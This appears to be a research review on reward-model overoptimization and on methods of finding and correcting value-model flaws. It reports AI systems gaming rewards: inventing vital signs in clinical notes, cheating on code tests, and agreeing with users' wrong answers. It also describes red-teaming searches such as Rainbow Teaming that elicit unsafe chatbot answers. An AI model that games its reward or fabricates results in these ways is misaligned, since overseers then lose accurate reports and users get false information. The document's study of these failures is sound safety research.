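Adv-RM trains a language model to write answers that one value model, the target, scores high and a second value model scores low. Each answer earns this search score:

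if the target's score is above the threshold: target's score − w × second model's score

otherwise: target's score − 25

The threshold is the target's average score for the base model's answers to the same question. The weight w is between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model matters much more than a very high one from the target. Here is how the formula would rank four invented futures with a threshold of 0 and w at 10:

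| Future | Target | Second model | Gap | Search score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prosperous democracy | 4 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| A surveillance society without elections | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 16 |
| A famine | −2 | −4 | 2 | −27 |
| A society of puppets that act happy | 2 | 2 | 0 | −18 |

A search for the largest gap between the two models' scores would pick the democracy, even though both models score it high. Adv-RM picks the surveillance society instead.

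A filter then keeps only answers that the target scores above the threshold and that have a search score at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. If the search scores of ordinary answers follow a bell curve, about one in 40 would be that high.

Bukharin and colleagues tested each part of the method by removing it. Under their strict definition, the method succeeded only if the target scored an answer above average while the stand-in for true value placed it near the bottom. The full method succeeded 93% of the time. The rate fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights on the two models, and zero without the threshold.

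On ordinary answers, disagreement between the two models had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). On the answers that Adv-RM wrote, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement therefore seems to be a useful warning only when it is extreme. Part of the −0.70 correlation may come from the search method, because it looks for answers that the second model scores very low, and that model is itself a fair guide to quality.

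Bukharin and colleagues report success rates of over 80% against three leading value models. Four human judges, who compared about 50 pairs of answers per model, put the rates at 100%, 83% and 79%. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

### Two rounds of retraining

In each round, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs of answers to the original training data and trained a new value model from scratch. Each pair contained an ordinary answer and one the search had found. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

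A chatbot optimized against the retrained model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one optimized against an ordinary value model. In the experiment with a stand-in for true value, its best performance was only slightly higher, and the main benefit was that true value fell much less after that peak. The retrained model's accuracy on a standard test of value models was 84.0%, barely above the ordinary model's 83.3%.

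The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224, because each round of search took as much compute as optimizing the chatbot. A simpler method, which trains the value model to reject random answers to other questions, was also quite effective, though optimizing against the resulting value model was less stable.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found benefits from adversarial retraining. Chatbots optimized against the retrained value models drifted less from the base model, and a language model judge preferred their answers. But the strongest version of retraining made the value model worse at predicting ordinary preferences.

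### Mistakes that both models make

If both value models overrate a future, as with the puppet society in the table, its search score is very low, so the search is trained to avoid it. This is a serious limit, which Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiment with a stand-in for true value, the two models were trained on the same data in a different order, so there was little reason to expect them to make different mistakes.

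Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared Adv-RM with a method of their own. One test measured how often a chatbot gave in when a user disputed a correct answer. Another measured how often it cheated on programming tasks, for instance by writing in the answers that the tests expected. For one of the three chatbots they tried, the results were:

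| Training | Gave in to the user | Cheated on code |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 34% | 4% |
| Ordinary value model | 68% | 57% |
| Adv-RM | 48% | 36% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36% | 18% |

Adv-RM helped, but many of the failures remained. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to biases in the training data that both of its value models had learned.

Their method replaces the second value model with an auditor, a small network that takes the target's internal activity as input. A language model searches for high-scoring answers that the auditor doesn't flag, and the auditor learns to flag them. During later optimization, the more strongly the auditor flags an answer, the more the method lowers its score. In the tests, good answers kept about 80% of their score, while exploits kept 5% to 7%.

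An auditor can still miss a new kind of flaw. When Beigi and colleagues trained an auditor on flattery or excessive length and tested it on code cheating, it did little better than guessing. An auditor also has little evidence to use when the target model's internals barely reflect the flaw.

Asking a language model for the second opinion doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language models preferred the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. In the Adv-RM experiments, human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks on one value model, but a large language model confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks may have fooled the language model as well.

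A larger value model does not solve the problem either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight value models on pairs of answers, one sound and one designed to exploit them. Each model preferred the sound answer in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but every model did poorly on at least one kind of exploit. When the exploit was to remove cautious wording, one model chose the sound answer only 21% of the time and another 40%. If Adv-RM used those two models as its pair, its search would tend to avoid answers that expose one of their worst shared mistakes.

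### Strange futures that may be good

Adv-RM saves money by automatically labeling each answer it finds as worse than an ordinary one, without asking people. This is reasonable for gibberish, which nobody wants from a chatbot, but even those labels can be wrong. Human judges didn't confirm 21% of the attacks on the largest value model, so a similar share of the automatic labels could be wrong or doubtful.

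The risk is greater with social futures. Suppose the target model gives a society without money a high score and the second model gives it a very low one. Neither was trained on labels for anything similar, so their disagreement mostly reflects a lack of data, but Adv-RM would still label the society as worse than an ordinary one. In 1700, a society without slavery in which nearly every child survived would have looked very strange compared with known societies, and the same rule could have labeled it as worse than them.

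Retraining on such labels may teach the value model to give unfamiliar futures low scores in general. An optimizer would then avoid unfamiliar disasters, but it would also pass over unfamiliar futures that were much better than the present. The developers would probably never discover the mistake, because raters wouldn't see the futures the optimizer had rejected.

Beigi and colleagues also warn against treating every high-scoring answer as an exploit. They compare each one with a pair of answers that people have already ranked. They flag it as suspicious if it outscores the preferred answer but differs from the rejected one in an unusual direction, as measured inside the value model. This test is more selective than rejecting every high-scoring answer, but it could also flag a future that is good in a new way.

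Searching for futures the model wrongly scores low could also help. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) starts with a generator trained to write answers that people prefer, then guides it toward answers that the value model scores low. A project could search for underrated futures the same way, but it would need a generator that reliably produces good futures for societies, and nobody has one.

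The safest approach is to have raters judge what the search finds, in either direction. This could be expensive, since 1,000 futures would need 36,000 ratings at about 36 ratings per future, as in Barnett and colleagues' smaller set of stories. Automatic labels would be easier to defend for text that makes no sense, and using them there would leave more of the budget for futures that are coherent but strange.

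### Finding a hundred flaws instead of one

A search rewarded for high scores tends to find the same flaw many times. In Adv-RM, adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final chatbot worse, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the extra pairs were too similar. If raters judge the results, repeats also use up the limited number of queries.

Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping the best result of each kind. For example, *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used it to find requests that cause chatbots to give unsafe answers. The search filled a grid with ten kinds of harm on one side and ten styles of request, such as role play or misspelled words, on the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one request.

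At each step, the program picks a stored request at random and chooses a different cell, favoring cells where it has had less success. A language model rewrites the request to fit the new cell, and the chatbot answers it. Another language model compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current request. The program stores whichever request led to the less safe answer in the cell. After 2,000 steps, more than 90% of the stored requests drew unsafe answers from each chatbot tested.

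Moving requests between cells worked better than developing each cell separately, because a trick that succeeds for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to succeed for another. But moving requests can also fill the grid with near copies, so Samvelyan and colleagues discarded rewrites that were too similar to the original. Without this rule, 99% of the requests worked, compared with 92% with it, but their wording overlapped nearly twice as much by one measure.

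For social futures, one side of the grid might list forms of government and the other possible harms, such as loss of privacy or neglect of old people. Each cell would hold the future that the value model seems to overrate most. Raters would then see a hundred different problems instead of a hundred versions of a surveillance society. The program would still need evidence that a future is overrated, so quality-diversity search doesn't remove the problem of shared mistakes.

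Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, trained several language models to specialize in different parts of a grid. Compared with earlier ways of training such models, this filled about 28% more of the grid and raised the quality-diversity score, the total quality of the best results in each cell, by about 26%.

These methods organize the search around a grid of categories chosen in advance, so they may keep only one example of a problem that the grid doesn't distinguish, or miss it completely. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups requests by the similarity of their text. But Wang and colleagues argue that differences in wording often don't correspond to different strategies. Two stories about societies could likewise use very different words and have the same flaw.

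### When the search finds nothing

After two rounds, Adv-RM stopped finding answers that the value model wrongly scored high. This could mean that few remained, or that this search could no longer find them.

Suppose a project draws 10,000 futures at random from a generator and finds no badly overrated ones. It can conclude with 95% confidence that such futures make up less than about 3 in 10,000 of the generator's output. If the true rate is just below that limit, an optimizer that compares a million futures will encounter nearly 300 of them. A trained search covers a wider range of futures than random sampling, but if it finds no overrated ones, that doesn't give a similar limit, because nobody knows which futures it was unlikely to try.

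Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) show in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* how misleading a failed search can be. They gave random gibberish to the value model that ranked first on a leading benchmark. The gibberish scored −3.4 on average, compared with 17.5 for answers from GPT-5, and none of it scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same question. From these results alone, one would wrongly conclude that the model was good at rejecting gibberish.

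Next they trained a language model to search for gibberish that scored well. The language model wrote text, a program replaced each fragment with another according to a fixed list, and the value model scored the result. At first, about 1% of the scrambled answers scored higher than GPT-5's answers. After training, all 800 test answers did, with an average score of 43.8. Adv-RM would be very unlikely to find these answers, because its search stays close to ordinary language.

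Retraining can also stop known attacks without stopping new ones. Samvelyan and colleagues retrained a chatbot on 1,200 of the requests they had found, paired with safe refusals. Other requests from the original search then worked only 0.3% of the time, down from 92%. But when they ran the search again on the retrained chatbot, 39% of the new requests worked.

The most thorough test comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that beat the program KataGo by steering games into positions where KataGo misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones. Further training protected KataGo from that opponent, but after more training of its own, the opponent won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the same strategy.

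In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained the Go program KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, they trained the program against the latest opponent and then trained a stronger opponent. The final program beat all the opponents it had trained against. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, won 81% of games against it, but only 4% when the program searched much further ahead before each move. Another opponent, trained with 26% of the computing power used to train the program, still won 42% of games when the program searched even further ahead.

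Go should be an easy case, since the rules are exact and every game has a clear winner. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. For social futures, people would also have to judge whether each attack had succeeded.

Fixing one flaw can push the optimizer toward another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalized a chatbot for long answers, a common way to counter value models that overrate length. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the chatbot also became more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Optimization without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

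They proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a real fix from one that has moved the problem elsewhere, even if the true value of every answer in the set is known, because the optimizer may produce answers unlike those in the set. The remedy is to optimize against the corrected value model and examine the results, including features that nobody meant to change. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two base models, because the same correction can work for one and fail for another.

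The strength of the later optimizer therefore matters. Beigi and colleagues stop training their auditor before the chatbot's final optimization because they assume ordinary optimization will be milder than the search the auditor has already faced. That may be true within a single project. But if a value model stays in use for years while optimizers improve, the assumption will probably fail, and the project will need a new search each time it adopts a stronger optimizer.

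## Placing labels where later optimization will go

A project can retrain its value model each time a search finds a future the model overrates, but a stronger optimizer may then find another. Instead, the project can work out which futures an optimized system might produce and have raters label those. Liu and colleagues point out that these futures may have been rare or absent in the original preference data.

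Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, turn this idea into a method called envelope sampling. They assume that a project already has a flawed value model, buys a few labels to correct it, and then optimizes a system against the corrected version. They want to find the best query distribution, which gives each future's chance of becoming a query.

### From scoring errors to lost value

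The theory assumes that optimization changes the probability of each future like this:

probability after optimization ∝ base-model probability × e^(β × score)

Here β sets the optimization pressure, and ∝ means we still have to divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a generator describes an ordinary society 99% of the time and a society of puppets that act happy 1% of the time. The value model correctly scores the ordinary society at 0, but it scores the puppet society at 2 when its true value is −1. With β at 4, optimization multiplies the puppet society's weight by e⁸, or about 3,000. The optimized generator then describes the puppet society 97% of the time.

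Regret measures how much worse this is than optimizing against the true values. It counts the loss of true value plus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and here it comes to about 2.0. Dandapanthula and colleagues proved that:

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × remaining error

Overrating every future by the same amount does no harm, so the remaining error is the variance of the gap between a future's true value and the corrected model's score, taken over futures drawn from the query distribution.

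The coverage factor measures how badly the queries underrepresent the futures an optimized system would produce. It is the largest ratio, across all futures, of the probability that the system produces a future to the probability that a query shows it. The factor must account for systems optimized against the corrected model, the true values, or any blend of the two.

This table compares two query distributions for the puppet example, before any labels have corrected the model:

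| | Queries from the base model | Half ordinary, half puppet |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage factor | 97 | 2.0 |
| Remaining error | 0.089 | 2.25 |
| Upper limit on regret | 17 | 9 |

The value model looks about 25 times more accurate with base-model queries because they rarely include the future it overrates. But the coverage factor is nearly 50 times larger, so the guarantee is weaker. Both limits on regret are well above the actual value of 2.0, so they are more useful for comparing query distributions than for predicting regret.

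### The envelope distribution

The coverage factor depends on the true values, which are unknown. So Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a set of plausible value functions and look for queries that keep the coverage factor low for all of them.

Suppose three value functions are plausible, and optimizing against each would produce a different system. A future's probability under the envelope distribution is the highest probability that any of the three systems gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities of all futures add up to 100%.

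| | Slow growth | Surveillance society | Society without money |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| System 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| System 3 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Highest probability | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Envelope | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The highest probabilities add up to 200%, so the envelope halves each of them. No system then produces any future more than twice as often as the queries show it, so the worst-case coverage factor is 2. Every other query distribution has a higher factor, because its probabilities must also add up to 100%. It therefore shows some future less often than the envelope does, and the ratio for that future is above 2. Showing all three futures equally often gives a factor of 2.4. If a base model describes the society without money once in 100 times, using its output as queries gives a factor of at least 40.

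In practice, the set contains every value function close enough to the current model's scores, as defined by two limits, M and S. M is the largest allowed standard deviation of the gap between true value and score, over the output of a system optimized against the current model. S is the most that this gap can differ between any two futures.

With this set, the envelope is a reweighted version of what that optimized system produces. Futures that the system rarely produces get extra weight, up to a factor of e^(βS). A program can therefore draw queries by running the system and randomly discarding some of its more common outputs. This requires no labels but can take a lot of computing. In one simulation, the program would have had to generate about 240,000 outputs for each one it kept. Dandapanthula and colleagues also describe a way to train a generator to produce the envelope directly. This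 method worked in small simulations, but nobody has shown that it works for large language models.

### A thousand rare bad outputs

A simple example shows how many labels this could save. A system can produce one good output, with a true value of 0, or any of K bad ones, each with a true value of −1. The value model scores the good output 0 and every bad one γ > 0. The base model produces a bad output with probability ε, split evenly among the K.

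Suppose K is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, so each bad output appears once in 100,000 tries. Dandapanthula and colleagues proved the following results, which hold with probability at least 1 − δ, or 95% if δ is 0.05:

| Queries drawn from | Result | Formula | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Fails up to | (K/2ε) × ln(K / (8 ln(1/δ))) | about 187,000 |
| Envelope | Succeeds from | 2(K + 1) × ln(K/δ) | about 19,800 |
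| Any distribution | Fails up to | (K/2) × ln(K / (8 ln(1/δ))) | about 1,870 |

Success means that every bad output has a label, and failure means that at least 12 don't. The thresholds leave a gap because the proofs are conservative. A direct calculation suggests that labeling all 1,000 bad outputs with 95% probability would take about 990,000 labels from the base model. If every query showed a bad output, it would still take about 9,900 labels, because many queries would repeat outputs that already had labels.

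The harm from failure depends on optimization pressure. With 12 unlabeled bad outputs and β × γ equal to 10, at least 73% of the optimized system's output is bad. At the lowest pressure the theorem covers, the guaranteed minimum is only about 1.2%, close to the base model's 1%.

These results need several conditions:

- Labels are always correct.
- The pressure is high enough that a system optimized against the uncorrected model would produce bad outputs at least half the time.
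- For the envelope result, β is also at least ln(2K) divided by the smaller of 2M and S.
- Queries are independent random draws. If someone could list all 1,001 outputs, labeling each one once would take only 1,001 labels.
- A label corrects only the output it is attached to.

The last condition makes a large difference, because a real value model generalizes. One label on a puppet society may lower the scores of many similar societies. If a single label corrected all 1,000 bad outputs, about 300 base-model labels would be enough to include a bad output with 95% probability. In this case, at least 99.8% of the envelope's queries show bad outputs, so one envelope label would do better than those 300, but many projects could afford 300 labels.

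### Doctors' notes and trivia questions

Dandapanthula and colleagues first tested envelope sampling on a language model that writes notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The value model was another language model, which scored notes for completeness. It gave credit for recorded vital signs even when the note-writing model had made them up. In one appointment, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked completely normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a pulse of 72 and several other invented numbers, and the value model gave it a perfect score.

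No doctors took part. A stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for true value by rating each note and counting invented vital signs. The project bought eight labels, and a fourth language model used them to rewrite the scoring rules. The researchers then trained the note writer against the new rules and repeated the whole process three times. The results after 128 training updates were:

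| | Before training | Base-model labels | Envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Original completeness score | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

Envelope labels prevented the damage but hardly improved the notes. After 32 updates, the two methods had produced equally few invented vital signs, so a short trial would have missed the problem. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference in invented vital signs runs from about 5 to 41 percentage points.

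The base-model labels covered part of the problem but led to weaker rules. In one run, those rules gave no points to a note that left out vital signs, but could give one point out of two to a note with some invented vital signs. The rules based on envelope labels gave no points to notes with invented numbers.

In the other experiment, a user asked a trivia question and suggested a wrong answer. The system could choose the correct answer or the user's. The value model rewarded agreement with the user, and true value came from answers the researchers had checked against web sources. There were 58 questions with two possible answers each, so there were 116 possible labels. The researchers calculated the effect of optimization from the formula instead of training a system.

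The base model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimizing against the uncorrected value model raised this error rate to 37.7%. After 256 labels on answers drawn from the base model, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those labels were on correct answers. After 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope, the error rate was 2.1%. Half of the envelope's queries showed wrong answers, since a plausible value function could have made either answer nearly certain. Collecting all 116 labels took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model.

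### Labeling what the optimizer produces

Instead of reweighting, a project could label the output of a system optimized against the current value model, which worked about as well in these two experiments. Dandapanthula and colleagues compared the methods on 192 clinical notes after 64 training updates. Three or more invented vital signs appeared in 29 notes with base-model labels, 4 with envelope labels and 1 with labels on the optimized system's output. In the trivia experiment, the error after 256 labels fell to 4.8% with labels on the optimized system's answers and 2.1% with envelope labels.

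The envelope has a clearer advantage when some bad futures are more overrated than others. One simulation had four bad outputs, which the value model scored 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. With β at 2, the optimized system produced the first about 400 times as often as the second. Labels on its output therefore corrected the first score but not the other three, so those outputs could then replace the first. Regret stayed above 3.4, compared with about 4.0 with no labels. With 64 envelope labels, it fell below 0.2.

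Labeling only what the optimizer produces also misses futures that the value model underrates, because the optimizer avoids them. The envelope gives more weight to rarely produced futures, so it can include some of the ones the optimizer avoids.

### Relabeling after each round

The usual alternative is to optimize a system, label some of its output, retrain the value model and repeat. Each round can reveal errors that remained after the last one. But this could take hundreds of rounds in a case like the four-output simulation if there were 1,000 outputs overrated by different amounts and labeling one didn't correct the others.

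*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this on a small chatbot. A value model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters, and value models with 70 million or 160 million parameters learned from its labels. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

Relabeling helped considerably. In the first round, strong optimization pushed true value below zero, but by the fourth, true value stayed positive even under strong optimization. It stayed positive even when the researchers trained the fourth value model only on the latest labels, so the improvement came partly from where the labels were, not just from having more of them. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best.

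The gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Restarting from the base model each round was also important, because a chatbot carried over from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimization.

Ideally, repeated relabeling would lead to a value model that stays the same when the project optimizes against it, labels the results and retrains, but this isn't guaranteed. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which repeated retraining converges to such a model, but the theorem assumes that small changes in the value model cause only small changes in the optimized system's output. They note that this assumption generally doesn't hold in reinforcement learning.

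### Why a fixed set of labels is slow

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why new rounds help. They study systems whose behavior depends on a weighted sum of known features. They measure coverage by how much those features vary in the output raters compare, relative to the ideal system's output. A large value of their coverage number C means the base model's output is a poor guide to the features that matter.

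For a hard case, imagine that the ideal system would produce many kinds of future equally often, but the base model nearly always produces the same kind. Most queries then compare two futures of that kind, and the answers contain no information about the others. Kim and colleagues proved that any method limited to labels on base-model output has this problem, however cleverly it uses them. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the numbers of labels needed to learn the weights to within an error of e are:

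| Source of labels | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Base model only | C / e² |
| The latest system in each round | the larger of R² / e² and C × ln(R/e) |

R limits how far the ideal system's weights can be from the base model's. If C is 10,000, R is 5 and e is 0.1, a fixed set would need about a million labels, while new rounds would need about 39,000 in total, or roughly four rounds of 10,000. Each round improves the system, which makes its next outputs more informative to label. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly argues that partly trained systems should provide much better coverage than the original data.

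More rounds don't remove the initial difficulty, because each batch in this scheme needs at least about C labels, and C can grow exponentially with R. If the first batch is too small, the proof doesn't guarantee any improvement.

Kim and colleagues also designed a method that avoids this dependence on C and needs only two rounds. Half of the queries come from the current system. The other half come from a fixed design, computed in advance, that limits how uncertain the model can be about any possible output. This design is similar to the D-optimal design described earlier. To use it, the project must know the relevant features and be able to generate any output the design includes, which would be hard with societies.

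The experiments support the case for new labels, though less strongly than the theory does. A chatbot's length-adjusted win rate against a reference model rose from 32% to 45% after three rounds of new labels, compared with 41% after three passes through a fixed set. But the chatbot trained on new labels had more labels as well as better-placed ones. Value models provided all the labels.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) shows how poorly old labels can cover a model's later output, even when the KL divergence is small. At a KL divergence of 0.1 from the base model, an optimized model could produce once in 100 tries a future that the base model produces once in 2.2 million. A few thousand labels on the base model's output would almost certainly not include that future.

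They also found that some training methods depend more on coverage than others. A chatbot trained directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate value model, needs labels that cover every system the training might produce. A chatbot trained with a value model and a KL penalty measured on its own output needs labels that cover only the systems near the base model.

### Checking outputs during training

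A project can also place labels while optimization is still running. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied language models that write programs and learn to cheat on a quick test. A full set of tests can catch the cheating but takes too much compute to run on every program.

The training method has the model write a group of programs for each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Cheating is therefore reinforced most strongly when few other programs pass. In a group of 16, a program that cheats is reinforced nearly four times as strongly when it is the only one to pass as when eight pass. So Li and colleagues fully tested the groups with the fewest passes first.

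At the start, about a quarter of the programs were cheating. On one set of problems, this method brought cheating close to zero within about ten training steps. Testing randomly chosen groups under the same budget rule left cheating at 36% to 52% and used about twice as many full tests. But the method worked only with an extra penalty for cheating. When programs caught cheating got the same score as ordinary failures, testing the groups with the fewest passes did no better than testing random ones.

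For futures, this suggests asking raters about the high-scoring outputs that will most influence the next training step. But raters would have to take the place of the full tests, and training would have to wait for their answers.

### If true values are far from the scores

Envelope sampling assumes that the true values lie within the limits M and S of the current scores. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a project usually can't check this.

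The assumption had to hold in both experiments because the scales were so short. Each note's score and true rating were between 0 and 1, so the gap between the two could differ by at most 2 from one note to another. In the trivia experiment, the gap could differ by at most 3. The researchers' settings for S allowed for these differences, and their settings for M were also wide enough.

The futures of societies have no such natural limits. Suppose a value model scores a siren world at 10 when its true value is −100, while an ordinary society has both a score and a true value of 0. The gap between score and true value is 110 for the siren world and 0 for the ordinary society. If S is less than the difference of 110, the true values lie outside the set and the guarantee no longer applies.

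Making S very large doesn't help, because almost any future could then be the best one under some plausible value function, and the envelope would give nearly every future an equal share. The coverage factor would approach the number of possible futures, which was about a million in the example of ten attributes with four levels each. This problem began to appear in simulations, where adding harmless rare outputs increased the number of labels needed, because the envelope can't distinguish a harmless output from a harmful one before someone labels it. Cutting regret by more than 90% took up to 16 labels with 5 possible outputs and up to 64 labels with 17 outputs.

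A project could have raters score futures from 0 to 10 and restrict the value model to the same range. This would bound S and M, but raters might give both a famine and human extinction a 0, and the optimizer would then treat them as equally bad. Sampling could also become impractical, because with β at 4 and S at 10 the maximum extra weight is e⁴⁰.

The project also has to know how strong the later optimization will be. In the trivia experiment, with queries designed for each level of optimization, 64 envelope labels left an error of 4.5% at β = 1, 20% at β = 4 and 47% at β = 8. A project that chose its labels for weak optimization would have no guarantee if someone later used a stronger optimizer.

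### If the base model cannot produce the future

In this theory, optimization only changes how often the base model's existing outputs appear. A future that has zero probability under the base model stays at zero, so the envelope never selects it as a query. Leaving it out is safe as long as the final system can't produce it either.

The guarantee fails if the project later switches to a better generator. Suppose the original generator could not describe a society of digital minds but the new one can. The labeled futures would include no such societies, and the coverage factor for them would be infinite. The value model might still score them correctly by generalizing from other futures, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

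Very rare futures are difficult too. The bad outputs in the two experiments were only moderately rare, at 1.6% of notes and 3.1% of trivia answers. A future with a base-model probability of one in a trillion can still become common under optimization once β times its score advantage exceeds about 28, but a test with weaker optimization might never produce it.

Even when the envelope selects a dangerous future, raters may miss the danger, as they would with a siren world. The stand-ins for raters in these experiments could check against the appointment transcripts or the verified answers, but people judging a future society would have no such reference.

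## How many labels would be enough

The methods described so far help a project decide where to place its labels. How many labels it needs depends mostly on what we assume about human values. Suppose analysts describe each future by ten features, each measured from 0 to 1, and want to know how raters would judge any combination of them, to within 1% on each feature. If raters never make mistakes, the numbers are roughly:

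| Assumption | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Futures with similar features have similar values | 10²⁰ |
| A future is acceptable if every feature is below its own limit | 70 |
| A future's value is a weighted sum of its features | 11 |

One rater could provide 70 labels in an afternoon, but no project could ever collect 10²⁰.

### If values could be almost anything

Under the first assumption, a label provides information only about futures close to the labeled one, so the project needs a label in every part of the space. Dividing each of d features into steps of size ε produces this many cells:

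(1/ε)^d

The covering number is the smallest number of points needed to put every future within a chosen distance of at least one of them, and it grows at about the same rate. At a resolution of 10%, one feature needs 10 labels, three features need 1,000, and ten need 10 billion. A million raters who each judged one future a minute, eight hours a day, could finish the 10 billion in three weeks, but at a resolution of 1%, ten features would take them about 570 million years.

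Choosing queries cleverly doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because any grid cell without a label could contain a dip in value. The dip is shallow and probably harmless if values change smoothly, but the project needs a much finer grid if a single detail, such as a ban on emigration, can reverse raters' verdict.

Ten features may also vary in fewer than ten independent ways. Income, health and education tend to rise together, so most realistic futures may lie close to a surface with only three or four dimensions. Covering that surface at a resolution of 10% would take 1,000 to 10,000 labels, but that number is enough only while the optimizer stays near the surface.

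### If values follow a simple rule

When each feature has its own limit, a project can start from a future that raters accept, raise one feature at a time, and use binary search (asking about the midpoint each time, as in the earlier surveillance example) to find where they begin to object. Finding ten limits takes about 70 labels, at about seven each. When value is a weighted sum of ten features, the project can calculate every weight from 11 scores, one for a baseline future and ten for futures that each change a different feature.

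The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, extends this idea to other kinds of rule. Start with a set of candidate value functions and go through a list of futures one at a time. A future is a possible surprise if two of the candidates, f and g, agree closely on all the earlier futures but not on this one:

sum of (f − g)² over the earlier futures ≤ ε², but |f − g| > ε on the new one

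The eluder dimension is the length of the longest list in which every future is a possible surprise. If any pattern of values is possible, each future can be a surprise until someone labels it, so the eluder dimension can equal the number of futures. It can't be larger, as *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) points out.

For weighted sums of d features, *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) quotes this upper limit from Russo and Van Roy, where C is the largest allowed size of the weights:

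3d × e/(e − 1) × ln(3 + 3(2C/ε)²) + 1

With ten features and C at 1, the limit is about 338 for ε = 0.1 and 556 for ε = 0.01. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies this limit by only 1.6, but multiplies the number of grid cells by 10 billion. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives a limit that grows in the same way when raters compare two futures.

The eluder dimension assumes that the futures arrive in the worst possible order. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes a line of n futures that are acceptable up to some unknown point. Binary search finds that point with about log₂ n labels, but the eluder dimension is n. If raters see the futures in order from least surveillance to most, then after accepting any one, they could still reject the next. An optimizer that keeps moving slightly beyond the labeled range would encounter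 futures in that order, so n may be the relevant number.

Small changes to the rule can also make the eluder dimension much larger. Many neural networks use ReLUs, which output zero until the input passes a cutoff and then rise with the input. Li and colleagues proved that applying a ReLU to a weighted sum can make the eluder dimension exponentially larger than the number of features. The value can then be flat except in one small region, and the number of places that region could be grows exponentially with the number of features.

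Mistakes by raters add to the cost. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, studied a program that selects futures from a pool and asks raters whether each is good or bad. They proved that it can classify the whole pool correctly with about this many labels, ignoring constants and logarithms:

D² / Δ²

D measures the complexity of the candidate value functions. For weighted sums of features, it is roughly the number of features. Δ is how much a rater's chance of answering correctly exceeds 50%. When D is 10, the formula gives about 1,100 labels if raters are right at least 80% of the time on every future, and about 40,000 if they are right only 55% of the time. In a simulation, the program needed about 70 queries to reach an accuracy that took about 200 without active selection. The proof requires that the true value function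 be among the candidates and that raters not split evenly on any future.

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, studied a system that keeps acting and asks for a comparison only when it is uncertain. Halving its total loss takes about four times as many queries, and no method can improve on that ratio in the long run. When raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the paper's limit on the number of queries also grows exponentially with the range of possible scores. It is hard to judge the size of a gap from near-unanimous answers, as with the earlier query about prosperity and famine.

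### If the bad futures fill a small region

A simple rule can still take many labels to learn if it differs from other candidate rules only on rare futures. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) showed that finding a region of probability ε can take about 1/ε labels, no matter how a program chooses its queries.

Suppose futures lie along a line, and raters accept all of them except those in one stretch that makes up 0.1% of the line. The stretch could be in any of 1,000 separate places. Each time raters accept a future, the program can rule out only the place that contains it. To have an even chance of finding the bad stretch, it has to check about 500 places.

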